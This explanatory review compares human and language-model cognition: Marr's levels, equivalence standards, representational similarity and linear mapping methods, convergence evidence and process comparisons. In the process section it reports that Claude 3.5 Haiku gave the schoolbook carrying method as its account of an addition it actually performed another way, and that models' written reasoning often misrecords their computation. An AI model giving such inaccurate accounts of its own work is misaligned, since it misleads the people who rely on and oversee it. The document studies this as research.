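# Comparing how humans and language models learn and think: representations or processes

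## What is being compared: representations, processes and learning

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. These programs now hold conversations, take exams and write software, and in psychological experiments they often respond much as people do and make similar mistakes. For example, people are more likely to call a logical argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points to the same bias in language models.

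Researchers disagree about what it means when humans and language models make the same mistake. The two might reason in the same way, or they might work quite differently, with the model having picked up human biases from the text it learned from. Distinguishing these explanations requires looking beyond the answers to the information each system holds, the steps it takes from question to answer, and how it acquired that ability.

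### How a language model works and how it changes

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In their example, after "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the model picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs again on the longer passage. Strictly speaking, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

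A language model computes probabilities from a passage by first replacing each token with a list of numbers, often several hundred long. A stack of layers then processes these lists. Each layer computes new lists from the previous ones, mostly by multiplying them by numbers called weights and adding the results. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, a layer also brings in information from earlier tokens in the passage. The final layer's output is used to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass. The intermediate numbers, called activations, differ from passage to passage, while the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights.

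A training program sets the model's weights automatically. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the weights typically start out random, and the program feeds the model enormous amounts of text, most of it from the web. At each position the model gives its probabilities for the next token, and the program checks them against the token that came next. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the next word was "all", which the model gave a probability of 0.44, the error (in natural logarithms) is about 0.82; if it was "that", at 0.08, the error is about 2.53. Psychologists who study reading call the same quantity surprisal. The program then works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and moves the weight slightly in that direction, a method called gradient descent. Meta repeated this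 process over more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama.

Fine-tuning continues to change the model's weights by training it on a smaller and more selective set of data. Developers use it to turn a predictor of web text into an assistant. They first train the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses, then reward it for answers that people prefer or for correct solutions to mathematical problems.

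A model can also get better at a task with no change to its weights. A few worked examples in the prompt often help it handle the next case, but this improvement is lost when the conversation ends. Jurafsky and Martin call this in-context learning because only the context and the activations change.

Fine-tuning and in-context learning have different results even when the material is the same. A model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" can fail to answer who A's son is. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) starts from that failure. It compares models fine-tuned on a set of facts with models given all or much of the same material in the prompt, and finds that the two groups generalise differently. Anyone who says that language models learn like people, or unlike them, therefore has to specify which kind of learning they mean.

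### Representation and process

In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) defined a representation as a formal scheme for making certain information explicit, together with the rules for applying it. His example is the number thirty-seven, which is written 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Each notation makes some information explicit and obscures other information. Powers of ten are easy to recognise in Arabic numerals but not in binary, and the reverse is true of powers of two. Multiplication is manageable in both but much harder in Roman numerals. The choice of representation therefore affects which operations are easy, although a representation does not itself perform them.

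For brains and neural networks, the definition of a representation has to pick out internal states rather than numerals on a page. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to count as a representation. The state must carry information about some feature, the system must be able to exploit that information, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour towards the feature, and the state must play a causal part in producing that behaviour. "Information" here means mutual information, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z), where H is the average surprise at finding out the value of a variable. The state R carries information about the feature z if knowing z makes R any less surprising, so that I(R, z) is above zero.

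The first condition, carrying information, is very easy to meet, so the other conditions mostly determine what counts as a representation. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink the printer had in stock. A walker who finds the way with it uses only the information about streets, so in that use the map represents the streets and not the ink. Machine-learning researchers often call almost any intermediate state of a network a representation, which Yetman thinks makes the word useless for explanation. For comparisons with people, it is worth keeping the stricter sense, in which a representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that later steps use.

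A process is the sequence of operations that turns an input into an output, or experience into lasting change. Yetman's map also shows that different processes can use the same representation. One walker lines up the compass rose with a real compass, turns right where the map indicates a right turn, and arrives. Another holds an identical map the wrong way round, takes only half of the right turns, and reliably gets lost. An observer could not tell from a complete description of the map alone which walker will reach the station, nor predict a route from the rule "turn where the map indicates" without having the map. Predicting behaviour requires knowing both the representation and the operations that use it.

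### Two things that "mechanism" can mean

Researchers often ask whether people and models share a mechanism, which can mean a processing mechanism or a learning mechanism. A processing mechanism is what runs when a person or a trained model reads a sentence, answers a question or makes a choice. In a language model, it consists of forward passes. A learning mechanism is the process by which experience changes what a person or model can do. In pretraining, that process is gradient descent.

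Similar processing does not imply similar learning, or vice versa. Marr remarks that a child who adds two numbers from right to left, carrying where necessary, may be using the same algorithm as a supermarket cash register. The child learned it through lessons and practice, whereas an engineer built it into the register. Conversely, two children can have the same lessons and end up with different methods for doing sums. In-context learning complicates the distinction a little, because the model's ability changes during its forward passes, so the processing mechanism also does the learning.

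Whether a difference between humans and models rules out a comparison depends on which mechanism the researcher has in mind. Connell and Lynott (2024), in *What Can Language Models Tell Us About Human Cognition?*, hold that models can offer plausible insights into human processing only if they have a cognitively plausible learning mechanism and train on no more text than a person could meet in a lifetime. Fifteen trillion tokens far exceeds that limit. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, examine processing in 20 already trained models. They tested whether the layer-by-layer computation helps to predict measures of how people process the same material in real time. A model could fall far short of Connell and Lynott's conditions and still do well on this test. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics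 of the use of language models in linguistics, accordingly addresses the objections about processing, learning and the structure of language separately.

### Marr's three levels

Most of these authors place their comparisons on the levels that Marr proposed for analyzing any device that processes information. He explained them with a cash register. The computational level is about what the device does and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, splitting them into piles doesn't change the total, and returning an item cancels its price. Those requirements define addition regardless of how the register works inside.

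The middle level, which later writers usually call algorithmic, concerns how the device does it. Marr asks for a representation of the input and output and an algorithm that gets from one to the other. A register might use Arabic numerals and the schoolbook method of adding the last digits first and carrying. The algorithm depends a good deal on the representation, but a representation usually allows several algorithms, a point Yetman takes up with the map. The third level, implementation, is the physical medium. Different media can run the same algorithm, as when a child and a circuit of wires and transistors both use the schoolbook method.

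For language models, the computational level mostly concerns the task of predicting text, which already explains some odd behaviour. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary writing. One can predict a bias towards common answers from the training task without knowing what the model's layers do. Comparisons of people's and models' responses to the same input belong at the computational level. Comparisons of representations and processes belong at the middle level. Recordings from neurons or single units of a network belong at the implementation level, though researchers mostly collect them to draw inferences about the middle level.

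*Lost in Translation* (Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues, 2024) places similarity of representations at the computational level, along with behaviour, and keeps the algorithmic level for the operations that transform one representation into the next, because two systems can arrive at similar intermediate states by different operations. That may well be true, but it is no reason to move representations up a level. Marr's algorithmic level includes both representations and the operations on them, and evidence about one may not settle the other.

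Two systems can also solve the same computational problem with different algorithms. For example, Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio published two algorithms for how the brain gets depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. Perceptual experiments then ruled out the first as an account of human vision and favoured the second. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* reports that critics of language models as models of human reading make the same point about present comparisons, arguing that a match in behaviour does not by itself justify conclusions about the algorithm.

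Marr's scheme has no separate level for learning, but his questions can be asked about learning too. In pretraining, the problem is to reduce the error in predicting text, the algorithm is gradient descent on the weights, and the hardware is chips in a data center.

### Weak and strong equivalence

The philosopher David Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses an example that Owen Flanagan published in 1984. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. Somebody who had seen only the first five answers would conclude that it repeats whatever it gets. A better guess is that for any input n it computes

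(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n.

For the inputs 1 to 5 one of the brackets is zero, the product vanishes and n is left over. For 6 the product is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, which makes 126. The formula predicts 727 for an input of 7 and 2528 for 8, and suppose that the computer returns exactly these. Then its programmer comes along and explains that it really computes

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + (2n − n).

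Since 2n − n equals n, the two programs give the same answer for every input, but they compute it differently. Given 6, the first only adds 6 to 120. The second doubles 6, stores the result, 12, and subtracts 6 before adding what remains to 120.

Two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs are weakly equivalent. For strong equivalence, Buller also requires a one-to-one pairing of their intermediate states, so that whenever the first program moves from one state to another, the second moves between the paired states. The distinction goes back to the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued that a model of the mind has to meet the stronger standard. He defined strongly equivalent systems as those that run the same algorithm on the same basic operations. By that definition, a machine with a built-in doubling step would not be strongly equivalent to one that has to add n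 to itself, even if both followed the same formula.

Flanagan's intuition was that both descriptions should count as genuine explanations of the computer, since both fit everything it does. Buller replies that they are rival hypotheses about which states the machine passes through, so at most one of them is true. Preferring the tidier program doesn't settle which one, because brains may not work tidily. In a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg, people saw a list of up to six digits and then said whether a particular digit had been on it. They took longer with longer lists, but the digit's position made no difference, which suggests that they kept scanning to the end even after finding it. A brain that searches so wastefully could also double a number only to undo the doubling. Sternberg inferred how people searched from their response times, a kind of behaviour that provides more information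 than answers alone. But two different internal models can sometimes predict exactly the same behaviour, which is known as mimicry.

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, apply the distinction to Centaur, a language model that its developers fine-tuned on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices in tasks outside its training better than models designed for those tasks, but Richardson and colleagues rate it as weakly equivalent to human cognition at most. They call Pylyshyn's standard "hard" equivalence because they think a brain and a transformer are unlikely ever to meet it. They use "strong" for a looser standard of their own, which requires only that two systems share certain broad features of working on a problem, such as trying, failing and revising.

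Researchers take three approaches to this comparison. Some compare representations because they expect systems that organize similar information in similar ways to be alike in many other respects. Others compare processes because two systems can give the same answers, and even store the same information, while using quite different steps. A third group starts with behaviour and wants a model that predicts what people do across many tasks before anyone debates how it works internally.

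## The case for comparing representations

Neurons fire electrical pulses at irregular moments, while a chip multiplies tables of numbers, so nobody can pair the physical events in a brain with those in a language model. Researchers can still compare representations by giving a person and a model the same sentences or pictures, recording the activity in each, and checking which items produce similar activity within each system. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) expect the representations to match because brains and machines face the same basic problem of extracting structure from images, text and sounds.

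Even two human brains would not match in a strict comparison of their physical parts. *Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy* (2026) reports that people's representations converge even though their brain layouts differ. Artificial networks start from random layouts and also learn convergent representations if their architecture allows it. In a sample of 394 twins, representations were less heritable than layouts and were sensitive to the environment in which the twins grew up.

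Neuroscientists already explain much of the brain in terms of representations. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, give the example of V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Saying that V1 cells represent edges makes the area intelligible, because edges help an animal recognise objects. Some philosophers of science also require the parts of an explanatory model to map onto the parts of the mechanism it explains. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) discusses this condition at length. Cao and Yamins later loosened it to allow for abstraction, so that a network could explain a brain area without matching it part by part.

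### Representational similarity analysis

Suppose a researcher wants to compare how a person and a language model represent the words "cat", "dog" and "hammer". The person reads each word in a brain scanner that records activity at 500 small locations, which gives a list of 500 numbers per word. The model reads the same words, and the researcher records the activations of one layer, perhaps 4,096 numbers per word. The lists differ in length, and nothing indicates which brain location corresponds to which unit of the model.

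Representational similarity analysis avoids this difficulty by comparing lists only within each system. The researcher correlates the brain's list for "cat" with its list for "dog", then does the same for the other pairs, and repeats the exercise with the model's lists. With invented numbers, the results might be these:

| Brain | cat | dog | hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| dog | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 |
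| hammer | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |

| Model | cat | dog | hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| dog | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 |
| hammer | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |

Both matrices are three by three, however long the original lists were. The diagonal is always 1 and the lower half repeats the upper half, so each matrix has three informative numbers: 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3 for the brain, and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 for the model. The last step is to correlate these two sets. Subtracting each set's average gives 0.37, −0.23 and −0.13 for the brain and 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2 for the model. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 0.16. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, √(0.207 × 0.14) ≈ 0.170, gives a correlation of about 0.94.

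The score is high even though the words are all more alike in the model than in the brain, because a correlation ignores the overall level of similarity. The score also depends on the kind of correlation. Some researchers correlate only the rank order of the pairs, which gives 0.5 here because "hammer" is slightly closer to "dog" in the brain and slightly closer to "cat" in the model. Three pairs are far too few for a real study, but a hundred words make 4,950 pairs.

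### Linear mapping

With linear mapping, a researcher tries to predict the brain's activity from the model's. Suppose that a person has read 1,000 sentences in the scanner. The researcher runs the same sentences through the model and sets 200 of them aside. For one location in the brain, the predicted response to a sentence is

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where x₁ to xₙ are the model's activations for that sentence. A computer finds the weights w and the constant b that give the smallest errors on the 800 remaining sentences. Because a model layer may have thousands of units, there are often more weights than sentences, and the formula could fit the noise in the recordings perfectly. Researchers therefore usually add a penalty for large weights, a method called ridge regression.

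The researcher freezes the weights and tests them by predicting the responses to the 200 held-out sentences and correlating the predictions with the recordings. The researcher repeats this with different held-out sentences and at every recorded location, then averages the results to score the layer. Brain recordings are noisy, so the same person's responses to the same sentence differ from one reading to the next. Many studies estimate the best score this noise would allow and report the model's score as a share of it.

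A good score means that the layer contains the information needed to predict the brain's response, in a form that weighted sums can extract. Restricting the mapping to weighted sums keeps it from performing most of the computation needed for the prediction. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) add in *Contravariance Theory* that real neurons and model units both compute highly nonlinear functions of their inputs. Randomly chosen functions of this kind would be extremely unlikely to match through weighted sums alone.

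Both methods compare patterns across whole populations of units. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, point out that both methods ignore what any single neuron responds to. The two methods can also give different results. If a network contained ten copies of the same unit, its similarity matrix would change, but a linear mapping could split the weight among the copies. Yamins and Nayebi cite a comparison of many models in which scores from ridge regression and representational similarity analysis correlated at 0.73. How highly a model ranks in similarity to the brain therefore depends somewhat on the method.

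### Evidence that representations converge

*The neural architecture of language* (2021), by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues, reported an influential early result for language. The study used linear mapping to compare 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings from people reading or listening. The strongest models, from the generation of GPT-2, predicted nearly all the variation in responses to sentences that was not due to noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain responses better, but models that were better at other language tasks did not. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as a sign that the brain's language system is also built for prediction. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth suggest instead that next-word prediction simply produces representations general enough to be useful for many purposes,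 including predicting brain activity.

Huh and colleagues extended the question from brains to neural networks of every kind. They propose that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato, whose allegory of the cave describes prisoners who see only the shadows of real things, and they liken images and sentences to those shadows.

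They first compared 78 vision models using a measure based on nearest neighbours. For each picture, they listed the k pictures that each of two models treats as most similar to it, then calculated what share of the two lists overlapped. Models that solved more of a standard set of visual tasks agreed more with one another, while weak models differed in many ways.

They then compared vision models with language models using Wikipedia images and their captions, giving the vision model each image and the language model only the caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours among the captions matched the vision model's neighbours among the images. Language models with closer matches also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

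The highest agreement was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. If each list had ten neighbours, the two models would share fewer than two of them on average. Random lists from a thousand items would score about 0.01, so the agreement is well above chance, but most neighbours still differ between the models. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference. Part of it probably comes from short captions that leave out most of the picture, since longer, more detailed captions raised the agreement.

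According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), if brains also share this representation, models should resemble the brain more closely when they are larger, have broader training or handle both images and text. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, report a finding that fits the general idea. A language model's activations for captions align with activity in high-level visual areas while people look at the matching pictures. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* notes that combining visual and linguistic representations predicts these brain responses even better.

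#### Shared features and the brain

A correlation across models doesn't show which part of a model's representation resembles the brain. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) broke the representations of many vision networks into hundreds of thousands of dimensions, each a direction along which images vary. They then measured how widely other networks shared each dimension. The dimensions that most resembled human brain activity were those that diverse networks shared. Fewer than ten of the most widely shared dimensions preserved nearly all of a network's similarity to the brain.

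*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) also found that, among 162 vision models, those with more widely shared dimensions better predicted recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area that monkeys use to recognise objects. The correlation was 0.74. Further training on human judgements of similarity made eight of nine models more like other models.

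Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, varied the material instead of the models. They developed a method for finding sentences and images that high-performing models represent similarly, and others that they represent differently. The match between models and brains was predictably better on the material that the models represented similarly. This is stronger evidence than a comparison across models, because models differ in size, design and training all at once. They conclude that models resemble brains because both have converged on the same representations.

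A newer study, *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026), complicates that conclusion. It measured, for each image, how much human brains agree with one another and how much vision models do. The two were only weakly related, even in high-level visual areas. Hosseini and colleagues measured how well models predict brains rather than agreement among brains, so both findings can be right. Still, if brains and models had converged on one representation, one would expect the same images to produce high agreement in both groups.

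#### What counts as a high score

Several papers from 2026 question how much of the measured agreement comes from learning. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) re-examine Huh and colleagues' evidence by calibrating similarity scores against scores for randomly paired inputs. If mismatched captions and images also score well, a high score for the correct pairs means little. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), their work suggests that some of the apparent convergence may be spurious correlation.

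*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similar problem for centered kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of representational similarity analysis. Language models with random weights scored 0.864 for similarity to one another, while trained models scored 0.612. Training made the models less alike on this measure, so much of the raw similarity must come from the transformer design they share. By contrast, when researchers use a linear mapping to predict brain recordings from a network, Yamins and Nayebi note that untrained networks often perform well above chance, but usually less well than trained ones.

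Researchers also disagree about what it means when very different models fit the brain equally well, which *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports has happened in recent comparisons. Supporters of convergence would expect this result, but sceptics can answer that a flexible mapping lets almost any decent model succeed, and that some features of brain datasets can also inflate the scores. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the representations are converging to. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests that some of the conflict arises because researchers use different criteria, and that two models may meet some of them and fail others. The evidence establishes that independently built networks share some structure with one another and with brains, but how much they share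 is less certain, and the most detailed results concern vision rather than language.

### Why one might expect convergence

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why models' representations converge. Each additional task rules out some representations that would work for fewer tasks. Larger models can represent more possible solutions, so two of them are more likely to find the same best one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which keeps large models from using their extra capacity to form needlessly different representations.

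They also show how images and text could lead to the same representation in an idealised world. Some learning methods make the similarity of two items approximate their pointwise mutual information,

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If "salt" and "pepper" each appear in 1% of passages and both appear in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as chance would predict, and their PMI in natural logarithms is about 3.9. Now suppose that every event in the world produced exactly one image and exactly one description. Two images would then occur together exactly as often as their descriptions, and a model of either would learn the same similarities.

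As a check, Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from how often they appear near each other in photographs, and compared the results with similarities that language models had learned from text. Both sets of similarities resembled the way people perceive colours. However, the assumption that images and text correspond perfectly is false for most of what people see and say. For example, no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a sentence can't convey everything about a solar eclipse. Huh and colleagues accept that models can converge only as far as their inputs carry the same information.

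#### The contravariance principle

The idea that extra tasks rule out representations comes from Cao and Yamins, who call it the contravariance principle. It holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions and that those solutions are more alike. Cao and Yamins picture all possible settings of a network's weights as a landscape in which height stands for performance. On an easy task, the landscape has many distant peaks, and a brain and a network could end up on different ones by chance. On a hard task, it may have only a few peaks, all close together.

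Cao and Yamins's main evidence comes from networks trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories. The training used no brain data, yet the networks' later layers predicted the responses of neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex better than any other kind of model. Cao and Yamins argue that shared information about categories doesn't fully explain this match, because a model given each object's correct category predicted the same neurons substantially less well. The match seems to arise partly because the network has to work out the category from pixels, as the brain has to work it out from light.

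#### The theorems of Yamins and Nayebi

In August 2026 Yamins and Nayebi expressed the principle mathematically, in theorems that relate two kinds of alignment between networks. In weak alignment, a fixed set of weighted sums plus constants converts one network's activity at a layer into the other's without losing information. In strong alignment, individual units match one to one, apart from their order and scale. Both kinds concern internal activity, whereas Pylyshyn's weak equivalence concerns only outputs. Strong alignment is also a weaker condition than his strong equivalence, which requires the same algorithm.

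For example, suppose network A has two units with values a and b, and network B has two units with values a + b and a − b. The networks are weakly aligned, because half the sum of B's units gives a and half their difference gives b. But they are not strongly aligned, because no unit in B corresponds to a single unit in A.

Most networks then pass each value through a nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. If one input has a = −1 and b = 3, and another has a = −2 and b = 4, A then has (0, 3) for the first and (0, 4) for the second. In B, a + b is 2 both times and a − b is negative both times, so B has (2, 0) for both inputs. The next layer of B must therefore give the same output for both, while the next layer of A can give different outputs if it uses the second unit. The networks have lost their weak alignment because their individual units did not match.

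The weak–strong theorem generalises this argument. If two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, every unit of the earlier layer that the task uses must have its own counterpart in the other network. With the function in the example, a task uses a unit if some inputs push its value above zero and others push it below, and if the next layer gives it some weight. A task is "harder" for a layer the more used units any network of that design needs there to keep its errors below a chosen level. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires at least 800 of them, at least 80% of the units must have counterparts.

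This theorem assumes that the networks are weakly aligned at both layers. The zippering theorem assumes weak alignment only at the final layer, but requires both networks to be "minimal", which roughly means that no unit in a layer duplicates what other units there compute. If both conditions hold, the units in the second-to-last layer must match, then those in the layer before it, and so on back through the network, like a zip closing. The exceptions make up a vanishing share of all possible weight settings. Yamins and Nayebi also proved approximate versions, in which a small mismatch at the final layer allows only a limited mismatch in earlier layers.

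Researchers don't yet know whether actual networks meet these conditions. Training doesn't pick weights at random, so it could in principle favour the exceptional settings, although Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to think it does. They suspect that large language models use a good share of their units, because adding more units still improves performance, but nobody has measured this directly. In transformers, the theory predicts matching components within each layer's internal branches, but only weak alignment for the residual stream, which is a list of numbers for each token that every layer updates by adding its results.

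#### From networks to brains

The theorems concern pairs of artificial networks that have similar kinds of layers and solve the same task. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard tasks. Extending the theorems to brains is an inference, which assumes that brains are minimal and that the mathematics of these simple layers describes living neurons well enough. They think evolution might favour minimal brains because they save energy.

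Language poses a further difficulty because a language model learns to predict text, while a person uses language to find out what others want, make plans and tell jokes. Yamins and Nayebi distinguish contravariance, which concerns two solutions to the same task, from the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns different tasks in the same world and predicts much less alignment. Comparing a language model with a person seems closer to the Platonic case, where there is good evidence of some agreement but no comparable theorem yet.

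### Language models as model systems for linguistics

Linguists can learn from a model's representations even if they only partly match the brain's. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald propose treating language models as model systems, much as biologists use fruit flies to study inheritance. They think a model shows one way a system can learn and represent grammar, and that each such finding gives researchers a hypothesis to test on people. They do not expect language models to replace linguistic theories.

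Futrell and Mahowald's evidence comes largely from inside the models. Researchers have found activations that carry information about the hierarchical structure of sentences, and have changed such activations to see whether the output also changes. Some of these representations apply across several languages. Futrell and Mahowald admit that models sometimes get the structure of a sentence wrong and do not always generalise as people do.

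The linguist Philip Resnik doubts that language models, being so unlike human learners, would have mechanisms that correspond to ours. Futrell and Mahowald expect more convergence than Resnik does, but their proposal to compare representations does not depend on it, because the comparison can be informative even when the mechanisms differ. Sharks find prey by sensing electric fields, while dolphins use echolocation. A scientist studying dolphins who could examine a shark's brain would still learn which parts of the dolphin's method are necessary for hunting and which are only one way of doing it.

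### How comparing representations reveals differences

The same methods can show that two systems differ even when their answers look alike. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) asked 211 students and several language models to rate 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic. The sentences included idioms, jokes and Gen Z slang. In the simpler comparison, they averaged the ratings for each type of sentence and correlated the human averages with each model's. They then used representational similarity analysis, which measured the distances between sentences based on their lists of 40 ratings.

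GPT-4 came closest to the students on both measures. Its averages correlated with theirs at about 0.6 to 0.9, and its distances at about 0.5 to 0.85, depending on the type of sentence and the prompt. Meta's small Llama 3.2 model did much worse, and with one prompt its distances between sarcastic sentences correlated with the students' at only 0.007. Larger models in Google's Gemma series were no closer to people than smaller ones. Noise can't explain the worst scores. Some drop from averages to distances is expected, since averaging removes noise, but two random halves of the student group agreed at 0.75 or more on the distances. The matrices in this study describe how people and models arrange their judgements, and the internal states behind those judgements could be arranged differently.

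Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, argues that people and models represent linguistic information quite differently even when they perform equally well. For example, when people rate how natural a sentence sounds, preceding text leads them to rate bad sentences higher and good ones lower. A preceding image has almost no such effect on people, but it does affect models' ratings. Without any image, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89, so a test of isolated sentences would have missed the difference. Lappin attributes the difference to people filtering out the image, while the model includes it in the context it uses to compute its representation of the sentence.

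Models can also differ from people by outperforming them. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", the verb "holds" has to agree with "man". People find such sentences harder as more words separate the subject from the verb. In one study, the largest version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model, given two example sentences, did better than people on almost all the nested sentences. Lappin connects this with the model's precise access to every earlier word, which human memory does not provide.

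In another comparison, people and five models, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o, wrote stories to accompany the same sequences of film images. The human stories scored 0.50 on a combined measure of coherence, against 0.32 to 0.45 for the models. They were also much harder to predict. Their perplexity, which rises with average surprisal, was 13.58 when measured with the model Qwen3-VL, compared with 3.12 to 4.31 for stories by other models. Some of that gap may exist because models learn from similar text and can therefore predict one another's writing more easily.

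Lappin's evidence consists of ratings, verb choices and finished stories, with no recordings from brains or from the models' layers. The ratings could come from a difference in how people and models represent an image, or in when and how they use it.

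## The case for comparing processes

Researchers who compare processes hold that explaining a mind means describing how it gets from an input to an output. Suppose two clerks answer questions from identical alphabetical lists of 500 customers. One always reads from the top and the other from the bottom. Both find every customer, but the first is quick with Adams and slow with Young, and the reverse is true of the second. Because their lists are identical, the difference in speed comes from the process each clerk uses to search.

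Zenon Pylyshyn counts two searches like these as different algorithms in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*, though he notes that many theorists would call them the same. Researchers can't distinguish the two searches by the clerks' answers, but they can by how long each answer takes. With a language model, they can sometimes look at the steps themselves.

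### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in 2024. The model correctly answers 95 when given 36 + 59. Someone who saw only the answer might guess that the model uses the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing 5 and carrying 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

To find out, the researchers replaced parts of the network with a substitute that imitates them but is easier to interpret, then traced how the substitute's units influenced one another on the way to the answer. The network added the numbers without carrying a 1, using two routes in parallel. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other worked out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Neither result is enough alone, but together they give 95,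 the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method, including the carrying. It probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, while training separately shaped how it adds. So neither the answer nor the explanation revealed the process. The traced routes may leave out some of what the model does, because the substitute model used to trace them imitates the original imperfectly. Newer models may also add differently.

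Richardson and colleagues report that the reasoning that models write out before answering is often a poor record of the computation behind the answer, and that it can be a worse record in larger models than in smaller ones. But if a task is too hard for the model to solve without writing down intermediate steps, those steps are part of the computation.

### Pylyshyn's standard

Pylyshyn argued that a program can give the same answers as a person without explaining the person's behaviour. In his view, an explanation requires strong equivalence, which includes sharing the same basic operations. He called these operations the functional architecture, which LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures* describes as supplying the primitive operations from which algorithms are made. Pylyshyn's 1980 article, also titled *Computation and cognition*, contrasts these fixed capacities of the mind with the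 representations and algorithms that a person uses on a given occasion.

An operation counts as basic only if the mind performs it without further cognitive steps. Otherwise a theorist could claim to explain how people play chess by proposing a basic operation called "find a good move", even though all the thinking inside that operation would still need to be explained.

The architecture matters because it limits which algorithms a system can run. For example, many computers can fetch an item directly by its name, so a lookup takes about the same number of steps whether a table has 10 entries or 1,000. The simple machine that Alan Turing described in 1937 can imitate this lookup and return the same entry, but it has to move along a tape. Pylyshyn says that its number of steps grows with the square of the number of entries, so a table 100 times as large would need about 10,000 times as many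 steps. In his view, Turing's machine only simulates the algorithm those computers run, and every description of an algorithm assumes some architecture, even if the theorist doesn't mention it.

This suggests a test, which he called complexity equivalence. It compares how the number of steps changes with the input, rather than the total number, which depends on what one counts as a step. Two programs can pass as the same algorithm if one always takes three steps to do what the other does in one, but not if only one of them repeats a step for every item on a list.

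The test is necessary for strong equivalence but not sufficient, as Buller's two programs show. One adds n, and the other doubles n and then subtracts n. If doubling and subtracting take the same time for every number, the second program is slower by a constant amount, so the two are complexity-equivalent. But they pass through different states, so they are not strongly equivalent.

Pylyshyn's other test is whether a supposedly basic operation changes in a sensible way when a person's beliefs or goals change. If it does, it must involve reasoning and can't be basic. He called operations that don't change in this way cognitively impenetrable. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to somebody who has just measured them.

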